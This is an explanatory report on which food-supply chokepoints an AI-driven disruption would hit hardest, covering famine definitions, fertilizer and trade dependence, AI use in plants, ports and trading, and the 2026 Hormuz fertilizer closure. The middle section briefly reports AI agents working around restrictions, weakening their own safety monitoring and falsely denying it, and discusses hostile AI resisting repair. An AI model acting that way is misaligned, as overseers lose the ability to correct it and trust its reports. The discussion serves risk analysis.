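# Which food-system chokepoints an AI-driven disruption would hit hardest

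## How people are fed and how a shortage becomes a famine

A food-system chokepoint is a place, process or decision on which so much food or farm input depends that nobody can quickly make up the loss when it fails. It can be a sea strait, a cluster of fertilizer plants, a government's decision to stop exports, or the software that sends trucks to shops. Farm inputs are what farms buy to grow crops, chiefly fertilizer, fuel, pesticides, seed and machinery. An AI-driven disruption is an interruption of food supply that happens because artificial intelligence (AI) systems malfunction, people misuse them, or the systems act against human interests. Such disruptions become possible as AI spreads into logistics, fertilizer production and trade.

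Researchers have published very little that directly models an AI-driven disruption to the food supply. Most conclusions about one are inferences from simulations and from interruptions with other causes, such as wars, export bans and cyberattacks. Those inferences have to start from how the food supply works on an ordinary day, because a stoppage of the same length can be a nuisance at one point in the chain and deadly at another.

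### From the field to the shop

The example here is a tonne of winter wheat grown by a farmer near the Black Sea and eaten in a North African city. Ukrainian and Russian Black Sea ports loaded 19 percent of the world's traded wheat, according to *Chokepoints and vulnerabilities in global food trade*, an article on resourcetrade.earth, the trade-data site of the London think tank Chatham House. The article's latest trade figures are for 2015. The durations that follow are rough working figures, not measurements, and vary a good deal by country and season.

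The farmer buys seed, fuel and fertilizer one to several months ahead, sows in September or October, spreads much of the nitrogen fertilizer in late winter and spring, and harvests in late June or July, nine or ten months after sowing. Spring wheat, which farmers in colder places sow after the winter, takes about four months. A truck then carries the grain to a silo. Its time there varies more than any other stage in the chain, from days to over a year, because one harvest has to last until the next. If people eat a harvest at an even rate over twelve months, the average tonne spends six months in storage somewhere.

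Moving the grain to port by rail or road takes two days to two weeks, and assembling and loading a cargo at the terminal takes perhaps another week. The voyage through the Turkish Straits and across the eastern Mediterranean takes five to seven days, compared with a month or more from the US Gulf coast to East Asia. Unloading, inspection and customs take about a week. The importer may then store the wheat in its silos for weeks or months. At the mill, workers dampen the grain for up to a day, then grind it in hours. Flour reaches a bakery within a few days or weeks, and a loaf sells within a day or two of baking.

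Wheat can go from a Black Sea silo to a loaf of bread in five or six weeks if nobody stores it along the way. Counting from sowing, it takes about a year and often much longer.

These lags determine how soon a failure hurts people. When one stage stops, people go on eating the food that has already passed it. If a shipment of nitrogen fertilizer fails to arrive in February, the July harvest shrinks, and consumers may not feel the loss until the autumn or the following year. If delivery trucks stop, the food already delivered lasts only a few days. The failures that hurt people soonest also tend to be the quickest to repair. Trucks can restart in an afternoon once the cause is gone, whereas a farmer who misses the sowing season has to wait for the next one.

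The timing of planting and harvest also limits what governments can do. *Assessing the resilience of global grain supplies to compound climatic and non-climatic shocks* (Verschuur, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2026) models grain trade among 177 countries when a shock arrives after farmers have made most of their planting decisions. Within that year, a country can draw down its stocks, hold back its exports, buy more or less from its usual suppliers, or pay extra to find new ones, but it cannot grow more grain. That limit is an assumption of the model, not a finding, though it follows from the nine or ten months between sowing and harvest.

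### How much rests on a few crops and on trade

Wheat is a good crop to follow because cereals supply so much of the human diet. In 2023, the world's food supply came to 3,016 kilocalories per person per day, according to *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, the national food accounts compiled by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Cereals, mainly wheat, rice and maize, provided 42 percent of it, oil crops and vegetable oils 13 percent, and sugar about 8 percent, so a short list of crops accounts for nearly two thirds of the energy people get from food. In Africa, cereals alone provide nearly half.

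FAO's *Staple foods*, an old undated page, puts rice, maize and wheat at 60 percent of the world's food energy, and Down To Earth's *Three crops rule the world* attributes a figure of 51 percent to FAO. Both are too high to fit the 2023 accounts, in which all cereals together supply only 42 percent. That 42 percent excludes the grain used to produce meat, eggs and milk. People eat 45 percent of the cereal supply directly, and animals eat about 35 percent. People directly eat 69 percent of the cereals in Africa but only 21 percent in the Americas. The more of its grain a country feeds to livestock, the more it can divert to people in an emergency.

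About a fifth of the calories people eat come from food that has crossed a border, according to Verschuur and colleagues and the *OECD-FAO Agricultural Outlook 2024-2033*. An FAO news release gives a figure that seems to conflict with this, reporting that 1,640 kilocalories per person per day entered trade in 2021, more than half of the average food supply. The two figures probably count different things, since animal feed, oilseeds for crushing and goods imported only to be re-exported all cross borders as calories without reaching a plate in that form. The fifth is more useful for understanding hunger because it measures what people eat.

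It is still an average, and few countries are close to it. Four in five people live in countries that rely on imports to some degree. Djibouti imports virtually all its cereals and depends on the Black Sea for almost three quarters of those imports, according to resourcetrade.earth, while Honduras bought 88 percent of its imported wheat from the United States. A failure that removes 2 percent of world supply could therefore barely affect one country while depriving another of most of its bread.

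### What counts as a famine

Journalists use "famine" loosely for any bad food crisis. Aid agencies and governments use a definition from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of governments, UN agencies and charities that grades food crises on a five-phase scale. Famine is Phase 5 for an area. The technical manual of the IPC sets three thresholds, and an area must reach all of them:

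- At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five suffer from acute malnutrition, which surveyors establish by comparing weight with height.
- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from outright starvation or from hunger and disease together. Analysts subtract deaths from violence and other trauma.

Under the manual, a death rate of 4 per 10,000 a day among children under five also meets the threshold, provided that the margin of error around the rate for the whole population includes 2 per 10,000. The area must have at least 10,000 people. In a city of a million, the whole-population threshold is 200 deaths a day, or about 18,000 over three months.

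Surveyors cannot always reach a place in crisis, so famine classifications have two grades of certainty. *What is the IPC?*, from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), explains that a famine "with solid evidence" has clear data on all three thresholds, while a famine "with reasonable evidence" has clear data on two and good grounds for thinking that the area has crossed the third. Both labels mean the same severity.

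Acute food insecurity is a much wider category than famine. People in Phase 3 or worse need urgent help, but most of them are far from famine.

| Phase | Condition of households | Acute malnutrition in the area | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, Crisis | Gaps in food, or just enough food at the price of selling essential assets | 10 to 14.9% | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| 4, Emergency | Large gaps in food, or emergency measures to narrow them | 15 to 29.9% | 1 to 1.99 |
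| 5, Famine | Extreme lack of food after households have tried everything | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The IPC assigns an area the worst phase that at least a fifth of its people are in. A family can be in Phase 5 while its district is not, and the IPC then calls the family's condition Catastrophe.

Acute food insecurity is far more common than famine. More than 266 million people were acutely food insecure in mid-2026, according to FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, cited in Food for Humanity's *From "Just in Time" to "Just in Case"* (2026). Famines are rare and local, and an IPC (2024) factsheet counted four confirmed cases in the preceding fifteen years. In November 2026 millions of people in Somalia faced high levels of acute food insecurity, yet IPC's *Somalia* (2026) reported that the risk of famine around the town of Baidoa had receded. "Risk of famine" means that famine has a realistic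 chance of occurring if events go worse than analysts expect. The same month, FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots as conflict continues to drive risk of famine* described two camps in South Darfur, in Sudan, where acute malnutrition had already passed the famine threshold. To be classified as in famine, an area must also cross the thresholds for food and for deaths.

The famine thresholds don't include food prices. The IPC factsheet lists food price inflation as a driver of famine, alongside conflict and extreme weather, but a price spike can push millions of people into Phase 3 without causing a famine anywhere. Treating a doubled wheat price as a famine overstates the harm, but waiting for a famine classification before acting is worse. Hunger comes first, then wasting, then deaths, and a round of IPC analysis usually takes one to three months. According to the factsheet, many people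 will have died by the time officials announce a famine. A chokepoint should therefore be judged by how quickly its disruption causes serious hunger, which begins well before the famine thresholds are met.

### Entitlement

The world's food supply averages 3,016 kilocalories per person a day, well above the 2,350 that the IPC manual treats as adequate, and even Africa's average of 2,556 clears that level. People still starve because some of them cannot get enough of that food. The economist Amartya Sen used the term entitlement for a person's ability to get food by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it as a gift or as aid. Someone can lose that ability even when food is plentiful. If the price of food doubles, a household that spent 10 percent of its income on food must spend 20 percent to eat as before. A household that spent 60 percent would need 120 percent, so it eats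 less even though the food supply has not shrunk. A farm laborer whose employer cannot get diesel loses wages, and may be unable to buy food months before the smaller harvest comes in. A family that lives on aid loses its food when the deliveries stop. UN News' *What is famine?* ties famine deaths to a lack of access to food, whether because the food does not exist or because people cannot get it.

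### A yardstick for chokepoints

Resourcetrade.earth judges how much a trade chokepoint matters to a country by the share of imports that passes through it, the ease of finding other routes or suppliers, and how poor or fragile the country already is. That works for straits and ports. Comparing a strait with a fertilizer plant or a piece of software also requires times, and an AI-driven disruption requires some measure of how far AI is involved. Six measures cover the ground:

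1. People dependent: how many people eat food that passes through the chokepoint, or that farmers grow with inputs that pass through it. A million people who spend most of their income on food count for more here than a million who do not.
2. Share of supply lost: the fraction of those people's food that stops when the chokepoint fails.
3. Time to harm: the time between the failure and the first serious hunger it causes.
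4. Time to repair: the time that people need to restore the flow or to replace it from elsewhere.
5. Usable buffer: whatever keeps people fed in the meantime, such as grain stocks, animal feed that governments divert to people, other suppliers, or manual working. Only what people can reach and afford counts.
6. Dependence on AI: how far the chokepoint relies on AI systems to run, and whether its staff have a manual fallback, meaning that they can run it by hand, telephone and paper when the software is down.

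The most important comparison is between time to harm and time to repair. If repair comes first, people pay more for food and some go short. The damage is worse if harm comes first, and it grows with the time between harm and repair, the share of food missing and the number of people affected. A buffer helps by delaying the harm. None of this depends on the cause, so evidence from a war or a drought can inform the first five measures. Only the sixth is specific to AI, and a low score on it doesn't guarantee safety, because people could use AI to attack an operation that uses none itself.

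For example, a country might eat 100 units of food a day, of which it imports 40 and produces 60, and have 6,000 units in storage. The number of days the stock lasts is the number of stored units people can reach divided by the daily shortfall.

| What stops | Daily shortfall | Stock within reach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of imports | 20 | 6,000 | 300 days |
| All imports | 40 | 6,000 | 150 days |
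| Trucks and shops | Up to 100 | What households have at home | A few days |

If repair takes 200 days and half the imports are lost, the country still has 2,000 units in store at the end. If all the imports are lost, the silos are empty on day 150 and the country has only 60 units a day for the remaining 50 days. If 100 units correspond to the world's average supply, 60 units provide about 1,810 kilocalories per person a day, below the 2,100 that the IPC manual treats as minimally adequate. Rationing to 80 units a day from the start, or about 2,400 kilocalories per person, would prevent this gap by halving the daily shortfall and making the stock last 300 days.

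A loss of fertilizer can cause the same shortfall, but later. If it makes the next harvest a third smaller, home production falls from 60 units a day to 40, and the shortfall is again 20. The shortfall begins only after that harvest, so the government has months to buy grain, if it understands what is coming and has the money.

All these figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone shares the shortage equally and that grain owners sell at the usual pace. In a real market, traders who expect a shortage hold back stocks and raise prices at once, so the poorest households can go hungry while most of the 6,000 units are still in the silos.

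When trucks and shops stop, stored grain hardly matters. Farm families can eat from their own barns for a while, but city households have only the food in their kitchens, and hunger starts within days. Deaths on the scale of a famine would take weeks longer, so a stoppage that ends within a week causes fear and some hardship, while one that lasts two months could kill large numbers of people even though the silos are full. Analysts often gauge a country's safety by its stocks-to-use ratio, its stored grain divided by a year's consumption. Here the ratio is 6,000 divided by 36,500, or about 16 percent, and it is the same just before each of the three failures.

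## How much AI controls in food supply today and how it could cause a disruption

It is hard to measure how far food chokepoints depend on AI. Most published accounts come from companies that sell or use the systems, or from consultancies that advise those companies, and they rarely mention how often staff overrule the software.

Much of the software in the food supply is conventional and follows fixed rules, such as keeping a tank at a set level, whereas AI systems have learned from data what to do. Owners let some AI systems act directly, while others only recommend a setting, a route or a trade for a person to approve. In fertilizer production, AI mostly recommends. Retailers appear to let it act directly more often, and grain traders are considering agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

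### Fertilizer plants

Nearly all nitrogen fertilizer starts as ammonia, which factories make from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen that usually comes from natural gas. Operators of a large ammonia plant must monitor thousands of measurements and adjust hundreds of settings, according to *AI and the nitrogen industry* (2025), an article in the trade journal Nitrogen+Syngas. Models trained on a plant's records can find settings that burn less gas, estimate quantities that a laboratory is slow to measure, and detect when a compressor is wearing out. The article puts typical energy savings at 2 to 15 percent but doesn't name any plants that achieved them. Where safety is at stake, it advises companies to start with AI as an adviser and leave the final decision to operators.

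The fertilizer company EuroChem has machine learning systems at all its ammonia plants in Russia, according to the company's account in *EuroChem rolls out machine learning systems across its ammonia plants in Russia* (Viktorov, 2025). The software monitors the process, flags deviations and suggests operating settings. EuroChem claims that staff now respond to deviations within minutes and that the systems bring in "millions of rubles" a year, which could mean anything from tens of thousands of dollars to several million at the exchange rate of the time. Development took nearly two years because the teams had to adapt the software to each workshop's equipment and existing automation. That tailoring probably makes one error less likely to affect every plant. EuroChem is considering similar systems for urea, a solid fertilizer made from ammonia.

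KBR, an American engineering company that licenses designs for ammonia plants, is trying to sell one AI platform, INSITE 3.0, to many plant owners. Applied Computing and KBR (2026) announced it in January, claiming that KBR's licensing relationships cover 50 percent of the world's ammonia capacity. KBR hopes to reach that whole market, but the number of plants using the platform is probably far smaller. In a March release, KBR (2026) described the software as an adviser that predicts problems and gives recommendations. In a June release, KBR (2026) said the first wave of customers for the AI features was still to come. By August, a KBR vice president was saying that the rollout had begun and that "top operators" had adopted the platform, but gave no number in the interview, AIChE's *Shaping the Future of Ammonia Production* (2026), which KBR sponsored.

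The clearest case of AI in direct control comes from outside the fertilizer industry. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators at one of its purification towers used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company handed that job to an AI. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the AI learned on it by trial and error. For six months, operators then reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. In early 2022 the AI ran the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard batch, and it has been in routine use for more than four years. ENEOS reports that the tower needs about 40 percent less steam than under manual control.

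Yokogawa developed the system with ENEOS and sponsored the article, so the account is favorable. It still shows that operators will leave a task to AI for years if the results are good. But the AI controls only two valves on one tower. Fixed rules limit what it can do, the older alarms and automatic safety stops remain active, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. An ammonia producer could copy the arrangement, though neither EuroChem nor KBR describes anything like it. People at their plants still decide whether to follow AI advice, and do the maintenance and repairs.

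### Ports, ships and warehouses

Only 76 of about 850 main container terminals, or 9 percent, have some automated operations, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. Fifty of the 76 automate only the stacking of containers in the yard. Many of these machines follow fixed rules rather than using AI. The count is more relevant to packaged food than to grain, because most traded wheat and maize travels loose in bulk ships that load at other terminals.

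All ten of the largest US container ports use some automation to plan, track or communicate container movements, but only four use automated equipment to handle cargo, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024) by the GAO, the US government's audit office. Union contracts slow the spread of this equipment. Many reserve certain jobs for union members or set a minimum number of workers, according to *Automated Terminals in the United States* by Port Economics, Management and Policy. Port owners see these clauses as an obstacle, but the clauses also keep people on site who know the work.

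At sea, AI is mainly used for forecasting. The consultancy Deloitte lists models that predict when ships will arrive and how long ports will delay them, so that staff can choose another route. Cargill (2026), one of the largest grain merchants, claims that its predictive software improves port and shipping logistics, and says it pairs such tools with human expertise. Ships still have crews. Autonomous vessels are only starting to move from concept to prototype, according to a passage from the UN trade body's annual review reprinted in IIMS's *Review of Maritime Transport 2025 Report published by UNCTAD*.

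Retailers seem to have gone further. Manish Kapoor, a consultant quoted in Fortune (2025), says AI can now reroute shipments in transit and rebalance stock between locations. Retail Gazette's *Realistically, where is AI actually transforming the retail supply chain?* describes Walmart's international rollout of "self-healing inventory" and of AI that keeps orders moving through its network. Neither source gives the share of decisions made without human involvement. If these claims are roughly right, though, AI has the most autonomy in the part of the chain that holds only a few days of food. That would leave retailers little time to catch a mistake, whereas a fertilizer plant would have months to notice a bad recommendation.

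### Grain trading

A grain merchant buys crops from farmers, stores and ships them, and sells them to mills and importers. It also trades futures, contracts that fix a price for later delivery, to protect itself against price changes. Merchants use AI mostly for forecasting. Leading traders combine satellite images, weather data and machine learning to predict supply shocks and adjust their shipping, according to McKinsey's *How agility and AI could rewire agriculture trading*. McKinsey reports that more than 60 percent of agricultural traders and processors are planning or piloting large AI projects. About a third of traders are deploying AI, and most struggle to earn a material return from it. The finding about returns is more credible than McKinsey's optimism about AI because the firm sells advice on such projects.

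McKinsey expects agents to speed up trading by shaping decisions and carrying them out. AgTechNavigator's *AI and operational agility set to reshape agriculture trading, McKinsey analysis shows* goes further, describing AI "recommending or executing trades in near real time". Both describe where the industry might go. Fully autonomous trading is "still a theoretical state", according to *Beyond AI* (Belt, Elei and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy BCG on commodity trading in general. It reports that people oversee trading algorithms at the most advanced firms, mainly hedge funds and a few energy companies, while many smaller traders still work with little automation. In November 2026, financial traders also said that agentic traders were "a long way off". *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they cite the risk of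 rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, though they also have jobs to protect.

Even if a trading desk were fully automated, people would still have to charter the ship, inspect the grain and load it, so trading errors would reach the public first through prices. McKinsey warns that badly designed agents could set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger another firm's order. Prices can also spiral upward when a rise forces traders who bet on a lower price to buy. A spike of a few hours would matter little to a household buying bread, but one that lasted for weeks could reduce how much food poor families could afford.

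### Three causes of disruption

An AI-driven disruption could start with an error or outage that affects many users, with people misusing AI, or with AI systems that hold control and act against human interests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes between misaligned systems, human misuse and organizational failures. It also cautions that evidence for one step in a chain of events is not evidence for the whole chain. For example, an AI agent breaking a rule in an office is not evidence that it could stop a country's food supply.

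Researchers described the first two causes before today's agents existed. In 2021, Victor Galaz and colleagues argued that AI was concentrating the analysis of farmland in a few corporations, which could let small faults spread widely, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*. The following year, Asaf Tzachor of the University of Cambridge and colleagues published a risk analysis of AI in agriculture, which AIhub announced in *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022). They considered attackers who disable farm machines or corrupt the data behind them, as well as an accident in which a system maximizing short-term yield applies too much fertilizer and damages the soil.

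Tzachor and colleagues catalogued possible failures but did not estimate how much food would be lost in any of them. They worried that small-scale growers, who run most of the world's farms, would miss out on the technology, though this would also protect those growers from the direct effects of its failures. *Expert Assessment* (2025) took up the warning and described a hypothetical fault that spreads through a food system reliant on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics.

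The table compares the three causes with familiar shocks such as droughts, wars and export bans. Every entry is an inference, because nobody has documented an AI-driven disruption large enough to test it.

| Difference from past shocks | Shared error or outage | Misuse by people | AI systems acting against human interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneity | Users of one system can fail on the same day in many countries | Attackers can reach more targets with less labor | Copies of a system could act together across industries |
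| Duration | Hours to weeks once staff notice, but perhaps a whole season if they do not | Until victims restore their systems, or longer if attackers return | No obvious end |
| False information | Accidental: wrong figures look normal | Deliberate | Deliberate, and possibly in the tools people use to investigate |
| Resistance to repair | None, though a few engineers may have to help every customer at once | Attackers adapt, but police can arrest them and governments can deter them | The system itself works against repair |

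A shared error is dangerous mainly because it affects many companies at once. When a drought ruins one region's harvest, buyers turn to another region, and when one distributor's computers fail, shops may find another distributor. Those alternatives disappear if they all rely on the same faulty software. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that shared models and infrastructure can make failures correlated. The number of food companies that depend on the same models or cloud services is unknown, but it matters more than the number that use AI.

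Small ordering errors leave time to correct them. A shop with three days of stock would run out in three days if deliveries stopped, but it would last 30 days if an ordering system sent it 10 percent too little food each day, and staff would see the gaps long before then. Errors in national stock figures or harvest forecasts are harder to notice because nobody sees an empty shelf. A government that believes it has six months of grain when it has four may wait two months too long to buy more.

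Attackers could use AI against food companies that don't use it themselves. The attacks on grocers in 2025 and 2026 came through ordinary business software, and AI could help attackers hit more companies this way at once. *How catastrophes impact access to food*, from ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after disasters, lists a coordinated cyberattack among the possible causes of global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a worldwide and lasting failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it. ALLFED expects the danger to grow as AI becomes more powerful. It also acknowledges that attacks so far have been small compared with the catastrophes it studies, so it is still conjecture that attacks could go from crippling one company to causing a worldwide loss.

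To cause a famine on their own initiative, AI systems would have to gain control of something the food supply depends on and keep it when people tried to take it back. The advisory systems at ammonia plants give AI little such control, although a system whose recommendations operators always accept is in effect making the decisions. AI agents in other fields have already exceeded their instructions. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

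The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. Neither company's cases involved food, and people regained control in all of them, but they are small examples of two entries in the table's last column, false information and interference with the means of correction.

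The response to a hostile AI system could damage the food supply more than the system itself did. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which systems become too fast or too entangled for people to oversee, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against people. Automatic cut-offs suit accidents because disconnecting the systems stops the problem, and operators can then restart them. Gruetzemacher argues that when a system is adversarial, governments should keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it early could allow the threat to return. Undamaged trucks and factories could therefore stand idle for weeks.

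In the most extreme case, governments would deliberately shut down power and production. Gruetzemacher expects this to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people and would reserve it for threats to human control. The paper recommends making food supplies more resilient partly because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that starves their own population.

### Whether people could work by hand

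People ran factories, ports and warehouses long before AI, and a skeptic can reasonably expect them to do so again if it fails. The fertilizer evidence supports this view. If EuroChem's recommendation systems failed, its operators would probably burn more gas and spot faults later, but they would keep making ammonia. ENEOS's operators can switch off the learned controller and return to the conventional one.

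However, the conventional controller is also software, so an attack or an emergency shutdown of computer networks could disable both it and the AI. Nobody runs a modern ammonia plant with telephones and paper, and operators would shut the plant down for safety if they lost its control system. At a food warehouse, people could still load trucks if they knew what was in the building and where it had to go.

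A distribution system run manually could keep people at the IPC's minimum by moving about 70 percent of the usual food energy, if everyone shared equally. Dispatchers could reach that level with fewer trucks by sending flour, rice and cooking oil first. At 50 percent, the average would fall to about 1,500 kilocalories per person a day, and many households would get less.

Whether an operation could reach 70 percent depends on how many of its staff still know the work and whether they have records they trust and can read without the software. Gruetzemacher counts the loss of skills through long dependence on AI as a form of accidental loss of control, and the loss of skills is easy to miss while the systems work. A company could test its own capacity by switching off its planning software for several days and measuring how much food still leaves the warehouse. The result would be somewhat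 optimistic, because a company that fails alone can borrow workers and trucks from competitors, who would need them in a shared outage.

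## Nitrogen fertilizer and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 a war cut off a large share of the world's fertilizer, which no AI failure has yet done. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In mid-November the UN was still asking Iran and the United States to let fertilizer ships through. The closure is the best recent evidence of what happens when a chokepoint for farm inputs fails, but most of that evidence concerns prices and shipments, because many of the crops it could damage are still in the ground or not yet sown.

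### From natural gas to urea and phosphate

Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat, rice and maize cannot use it in that form, so farmers spread manure, grow legumes in rotation or buy synthetic fertilizer made from ammonia. Most ammonia plants start with natural gas and work in four steps:

1. Steam reacts with the gas at high temperature to form hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
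2. Operators add air to bring in nitrogen, and a second reaction with steam turns the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and more hydrogen.
3. The plant strips out the carbon dioxide.
4. Compressors force the nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. Some of the mixture becomes ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃), and the rest goes round again.

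The plant makes urea by combining ammonia with the carbon dioxide it removed earlier (2NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O). Urea is a solid, 46 percent nitrogen by weight, and travels in ordinary bulk ships, whereas ammonia needs pipelines or special tankers. Because natural gas is both the raw material and the main fuel, a country that loses its gas supply also loses its nitrogen production. China is the main exception because it makes most of its ammonia from coal.

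Erisman and colleagues, in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed 48 percent of the world's people in 2008. If farmers had to do without it permanently, they could not grow enough for about half the population on the diets of the time. The figure does not estimate how many people would starve if fertilizer ran short for a season.

Production of phosphate, another main nutrient, depends on sulfur from the Gulf. Refiners remove sulfur from oil and gas, and fertilizer companies turn it into sulfuric acid, which they use to make phosphoric acid from phosphate rock. They combine the phosphoric acid with ammonia to make diammonium phosphate (DAP) or monoammonium phosphate (MAP). A blockade of the strait can therefore leave a phosphate plant in Morocco short of sulfur. Sulfur is also hard to replace quickly because it is a by-product, and refiners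 have little reason to process more oil just because the sulfur price has risen.

### How much fertilizer the strait carries

Estimates of the Gulf's share of the fertilizer trade range from 16 to 40 percent, mostly because analysts count different things. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *The Iran war’s impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* gives the Gulf countries' share of world exports in 2023 to 2025 as 36 percent for urea, 29 percent for ammonia and 26 percent for DAP. It also cites an industry figure of close to 50 percent for traded sulfur. For urea, Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* gives roughly 40 percent, while EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) cites an S&P Global estimate of 29 percent.

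Estimates for urea probably vary for two reasons. Iran officially reports hardly any urea exports, although the International Fertilizer Association believes it exports more than any other Gulf country, so the total depends on which figure for Iran an analyst uses. A count by country can also include Oman, which loads its urea outside the strait.

The strait's share of the whole fertilizer trade is lower because potash, the third main nutrient, comes mostly from Canada, Russia and Belarus. The shipping association BIMCO estimates that 16 percent of global fertilizer shipments normally pass through the strait, according to MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026). Others say 30 percent or a third of all traded fertilizer, perhaps because they leave out some of the bulky products that BIMCO includes. These figures are all shares of trade, and much of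 the fertilizer that farmers use never crosses a border.

The estimates in tonnes also differ. Food Security Portal says the closure blocked about 21 million tonnes of yearly urea export capacity. IFPRI's *Iran war* estimates that 3.9 million tonnes of urea were held back in the Gulf between the end of February and June, or 30 percent of the region's annual fertilizer exports, which implies a total of only 13 million tonnes a year. The 21 million figure measures export capacity, while the 13 million figure seems to reflect usual exports.

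The 13 to 21 million tonnes of urea that the Gulf exports each year contain 6 to 10 million tonnes of nitrogen, and the world's farmers use roughly 110 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year. If no urea left the Gulf for a full year and nobody replaced it, the world would lose roughly 5 to 9 percent of its nitrogen fertilizer. Lost ammonia exports and lower output at plants that run on Gulf gas in countries such as India would add to that loss.

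### Prices and shipments since February

Urea prices roughly doubled within weeks and peaked in April at about $900 a tonne on the main Middle East benchmark. Gulf producers ran most of their plants at reduced rates because they had nowhere to send the output and urea spoils in heat and damp. Plants in Bahrain, Iran and Qatar shut down for a time.

Other exporters filled part of the gap. China, which had been restricting its urea exports, announced in late May that it would lift the ban. By mid-June, according to BIMCO, world urea shipments were down only 12 percent from a year earlier, while phosphate shipments were down 28 percent and sulfur shipments 30 percent.

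That month Iran and the United States reached an interim deal, and the American fertilizer industry's trade body welcomed the reopening of the strait but warned that recovery would be slow, according to Southeast AgNET's *TFI Responds to Strait of Hormuz Reopening* (2026). Argus' *Saudi DAP cargo transits Hormuz* (2026) reported that three of eight Saudi phosphate cargoes stuck in the Gulf left within days, carrying 154,000 tonnes. But the recovery did not last, and Middle East fertilizer exports in September were down 70 to 75 percent, according to the cargo-tracking firm Kpler, cited in EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026).

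Even so, nitrogen prices fell. The Middle East benchmark was down to $450 at the end of July and dropped another $35 in early August, according to *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #24* (2026) from the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC), a nonprofit. In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) found that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels.

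China's decision is part of the explanation. Its urea exports fell from 5 or 6 million tonnes in 2021 to 0.26 million in 2024, then recovered to 5.8 million in 2025, so its government can add or remove supply equal to more than a quarter of the Gulf's export capacity by administrative order. The United States also exported more nitrogen fertilizer in the first half of 2026, and demand eased after northern farmers finished spreading it in spring. Some farmers may also have stopped buying, and a low price in August came too late for those who needed urea in May.

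Economists at North Dakota State University had expected nitrogen prices to take longer to return to normal. Their model, described by Food Security Portal, assumed that trade through the strait would recover to half its usual level by August and that exporters would keep their 2024 restrictions. Under those assumptions, the model projected that urea would stay above its pre-war price through the end of the year. With looser restrictions, it projected that 6.1 million tonnes would return to the market and the price would fall below its pre-war level by early 2027. The Gulf actually exported less than the model assumed, yet nitrogen prices came down sooner. Either the nitrogen market adapted better than the model predicted, or farmers cut back more.

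Phosphate has not recovered. Sulfur now makes up about 65 percent of the cash cost of producing DAP or MAP, up from 10 to 20 percent in the past, and IFDC reports that some producers have shut down entirely. Metal companies also need sulfur and can pay more for it. Russia has made the shortage worse by stopping Kazakhstan from exporting sulfur across its territory.

In March the UN set up a task force to plan fertilizer shipments through the strait. Its plan could start within 7 to 10 days of an agreement between Washington and Tehran, according to *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026), but the two governments had still not agreed to it in October. On 14 November Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the task force, again urged them to allow the shipments, saying that "what we need is five vessels a day with fertilisers" (AFP, *UN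 urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). If each vessel carried about 51,000 tonnes, the average of the three Saudi cargoes, five a day could move the 3.9 million tonnes held back by June in about 15 days, provided the ports could load them fast enough.

### From a missed shipment to a smaller harvest

Fertilizer has to reach a field at the right stage of the crop's growth. If a cargo does not leave the Gulf, the importer's warehouse runs low some weeks later, then the local dealer's. Farmers pay more, spread less or go without, and months later their harvests are smaller. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) argued in August that farmers were already making the decisions that would determine the 2027 harvests. It recommended tracking how much fertilizer farmers apply, because a country's ports can hold plenty of fertilizer that its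 farmers cannot afford.

The calendar varies by country:

- American farmers mostly had enough for spring 2026. The larger risk is to their 2027 crop, for which many buy fertilizer in autumn.
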